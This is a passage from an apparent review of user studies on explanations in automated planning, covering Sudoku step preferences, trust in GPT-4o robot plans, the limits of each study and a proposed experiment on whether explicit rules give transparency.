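In a test with 30 people, each participant made about 400 choices. The test compared the learned steps with the smallest possible ones on a new Sudoku. After 10 rounds of learning, participants preferred the smallest steps by 52% to 25%. After 30 rounds, they chose the learned steps 71% of the time and the smallest 11% of the time, and otherwise had no preference. The figure for an older learning method was 45%.

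This is good evidence that people have consistent preferences about steps and that software can learn them quickly. But participants didn't have to solve a Sudoku, so it is unclear whether the preferred steps help people reach the answer faster or remember it better.

### Trust in a planner

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, measured trust as well as performance. Their 30 online participants read plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms, and decided whether to accept or reject each one. They earned a bonus for accuracy. The plans came from four planners:

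- a classical planner, whose plans were always right;
- a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with one right plan and one wrong plan per participant;
- the same language model with an explanation of what was right or wrong about the plan;
- the same language model with a chance to have part of the plan rewritten.

Participants judged two plans from each planner. On average they judged 1.76 of the classical planner's plans correctly and 1.52 of the language model's. With explanations, the figure for the language model rose to 1.76, a statistically significant improvement. With the option to rewrite the plan, it fell to 1.38, though that difference could be due to chance.

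The improvement from explanations is less impressive than it looks. The explanations included whether the plan was right, for instance that it was wrong because the robot never moved a certain ball. People given explanations read this before judging the plan, but in the plain language-model condition they judged it before finding out whether it was right. Even so, about one in eight judgements made with explanations was wrong.

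Participants also rated their trust from 1 to 7, before and after learning whether each plan was right. Trust in the classical planner rose from 5.7 to 6.3, although it came with no explanation. Trust in the language model stayed just below 4, and explanations did not change it significantly. Chen and colleagues suggest that explanations may have shown people the model's limits. Rewriting raised trust slightly and seemed to make people less accurate, but neither effect was significant. The researchers suspect that some participants assumed a rewritten plan must be better.

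People seem to trust a planner mainly because it gets things right, whether or not they know why it chose one plan over another.

### What the studies measured

Understanding a choice involves the ability to say why a particular alternative was not chosen, predict what a change would do, notice when the model is wrong, and contest the decision or act on it. Most of the studies come close to measuring at most one of these abilities.

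| Study | Closest test | What the comparison group had |
|---|---|---|
| Eifler and colleagues | Prediction | A description of the task |
| Fouilhé and colleagues | Prediction | The same conflicts, in template answers |
| Leigh and colleagues | Acting on the decision | The same kind of question, without the tool |
| Zehtabi and colleagues | Contesting the decision | An apology, or a counterfactual |
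| Pozanco and colleagues | None | Explanations written by people |
| Rachmut and colleagues | None | A longer explanation |
| Foschini and colleagues | None | The smallest possible step |
| Chen and colleagues | Noticing a mistake | No explanation before deciding |

Even these matches are loose. People can score well in the family afternoon by predicting which goals will fit together, but also by trying many combinations or asking the software about each goal, so a high score reflects patience as well as understanding. The researchers could have tested understanding more directly by taking the explanations away at the end, changing one opening time and asking what would happen. Participants who understood the conflicts should be able to answer, while those who had only followed advice would probably have to guess.

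Chen and colleagues and Leigh and colleagues planted mistakes in the plans and schedules, but the task rules and data were correct. Nobody had to notice that a travel time was wrong or that the model left out something important, as the transportation customers in Lawless and colleagues' interviews did. The reconciliation experiment with the outdated map did not test whether people notice such errors either, because the commander's map was always the wrong one.

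None of the researchers tested whether an explanation helped people say in their own words why an alternative wasn't chosen. The managers and assistants at J.P. Morgan wrote down such reasons, but they hadn't received an explanation first, and the researchers compared their answers with the software's. Asking people for these reasons after an explanation would be the easiest test to add, since most of the studies already ended with a questionnaire.

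### Were explicit rules ever the comparison?

These experiments did not directly test the claim that explicit rules are enough, because no group had a solver's log, a trace or the written model as its only help.

The groups that got no help in the studies by Eifler and colleagues and Leigh and colleagues come closest to testing whether explicit rules are enough. They were given the problem, with its goals or jobs and the main restrictions, and in most comparisons they did worse than people who had explanations or the tool. This suggests that stating the problem is not enough for understanding. But the descriptions were in ordinary language, and some people were unsure what they allowed, such as whether a truck could leave a package for another truck. A full model would have settled that, at least for readers who could find the right line in it.

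Sudoku's rules fit in a sentence or two, and anyone who plays knows them all. Even so, participants in the Sudoku study strongly preferred some ways of reaching a cell's value over others, so knowing the rules doesn't make every argument from them equally easy to follow.

### Small groups, artificial tasks and home-made tools

Several of these studies had about 30 participants, enough to detect a large effect such as Leigh and colleagues' fivefold difference in median time, but not a small one. Chen and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations on trust, but the true effect could still have been moderate. Ye and Johnson's study of 20 auditors has the same problem. The larger groups came from online platforms or computer science courses, and nurses or production planners may not react the same way.

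In the studies of conflicts between goals, every goal had a fixed number of points, so a standard algorithm could have found the best combination without human help. Eifler and colleagues acknowledge this. They gave participants points because their intended users are experts who work out their own preferences as they plan, and paid volunteers have no such preferences about a Mars rover. In the first version of the study, they write that NASA employees would have been ideal for the task, but administrative reasons ruled this out. The scores show that explanations can help people pursue goals they are given, but not whether explanations help people decide what they want.

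The researchers also adjusted the difficulty, because people in trial runs gave up on tasks that were too complex, and tasks with very few conflicts would have been too easy. The benefits therefore apply to problems with between a few dozen and a few hundred conflicts, while a company's real problem could have many thousands.

In most of the studies, the people who built the explanations also designed the test. This is normal for early research and doesn't mean that the results are wrong, but it affects what the explanations are compared with. An apology, an answer worked out by hand and a deliberately longer text are all fairly easy to beat. The tougher comparisons gave more mixed results. Counterfactuals did as well as full explanations for wedding seating, and the chat did no better than fixed questions.

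### A more direct experiment

A direct test of the transparency claim would not be hard to design. Researchers could take a fund with 30 projects and give one group the written model, a second the solver's log, a third the minimal conflict for a rejected project, a fourth the best alternative that includes that project, and a fifth only the result.

After removing these materials, the researchers would ask everyone the same questions. Why did this project lose? Which projects would win if the budget were one unit smaller? Given the suppliers' invoices, is anything in the fund's data wrong? What could the sponsor do before the next round? People would also rate how well they understood the decision, which would show how often they felt they understood it but answered wrongly.

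If explicit rules are enough, the group with the written model should do about as well as the others on all four questions. That group would probably do better than the others on the invoice question, because only it would have seen every price. It might do badly on the budget question, because few people can solve a problem with 30 projects in their heads.
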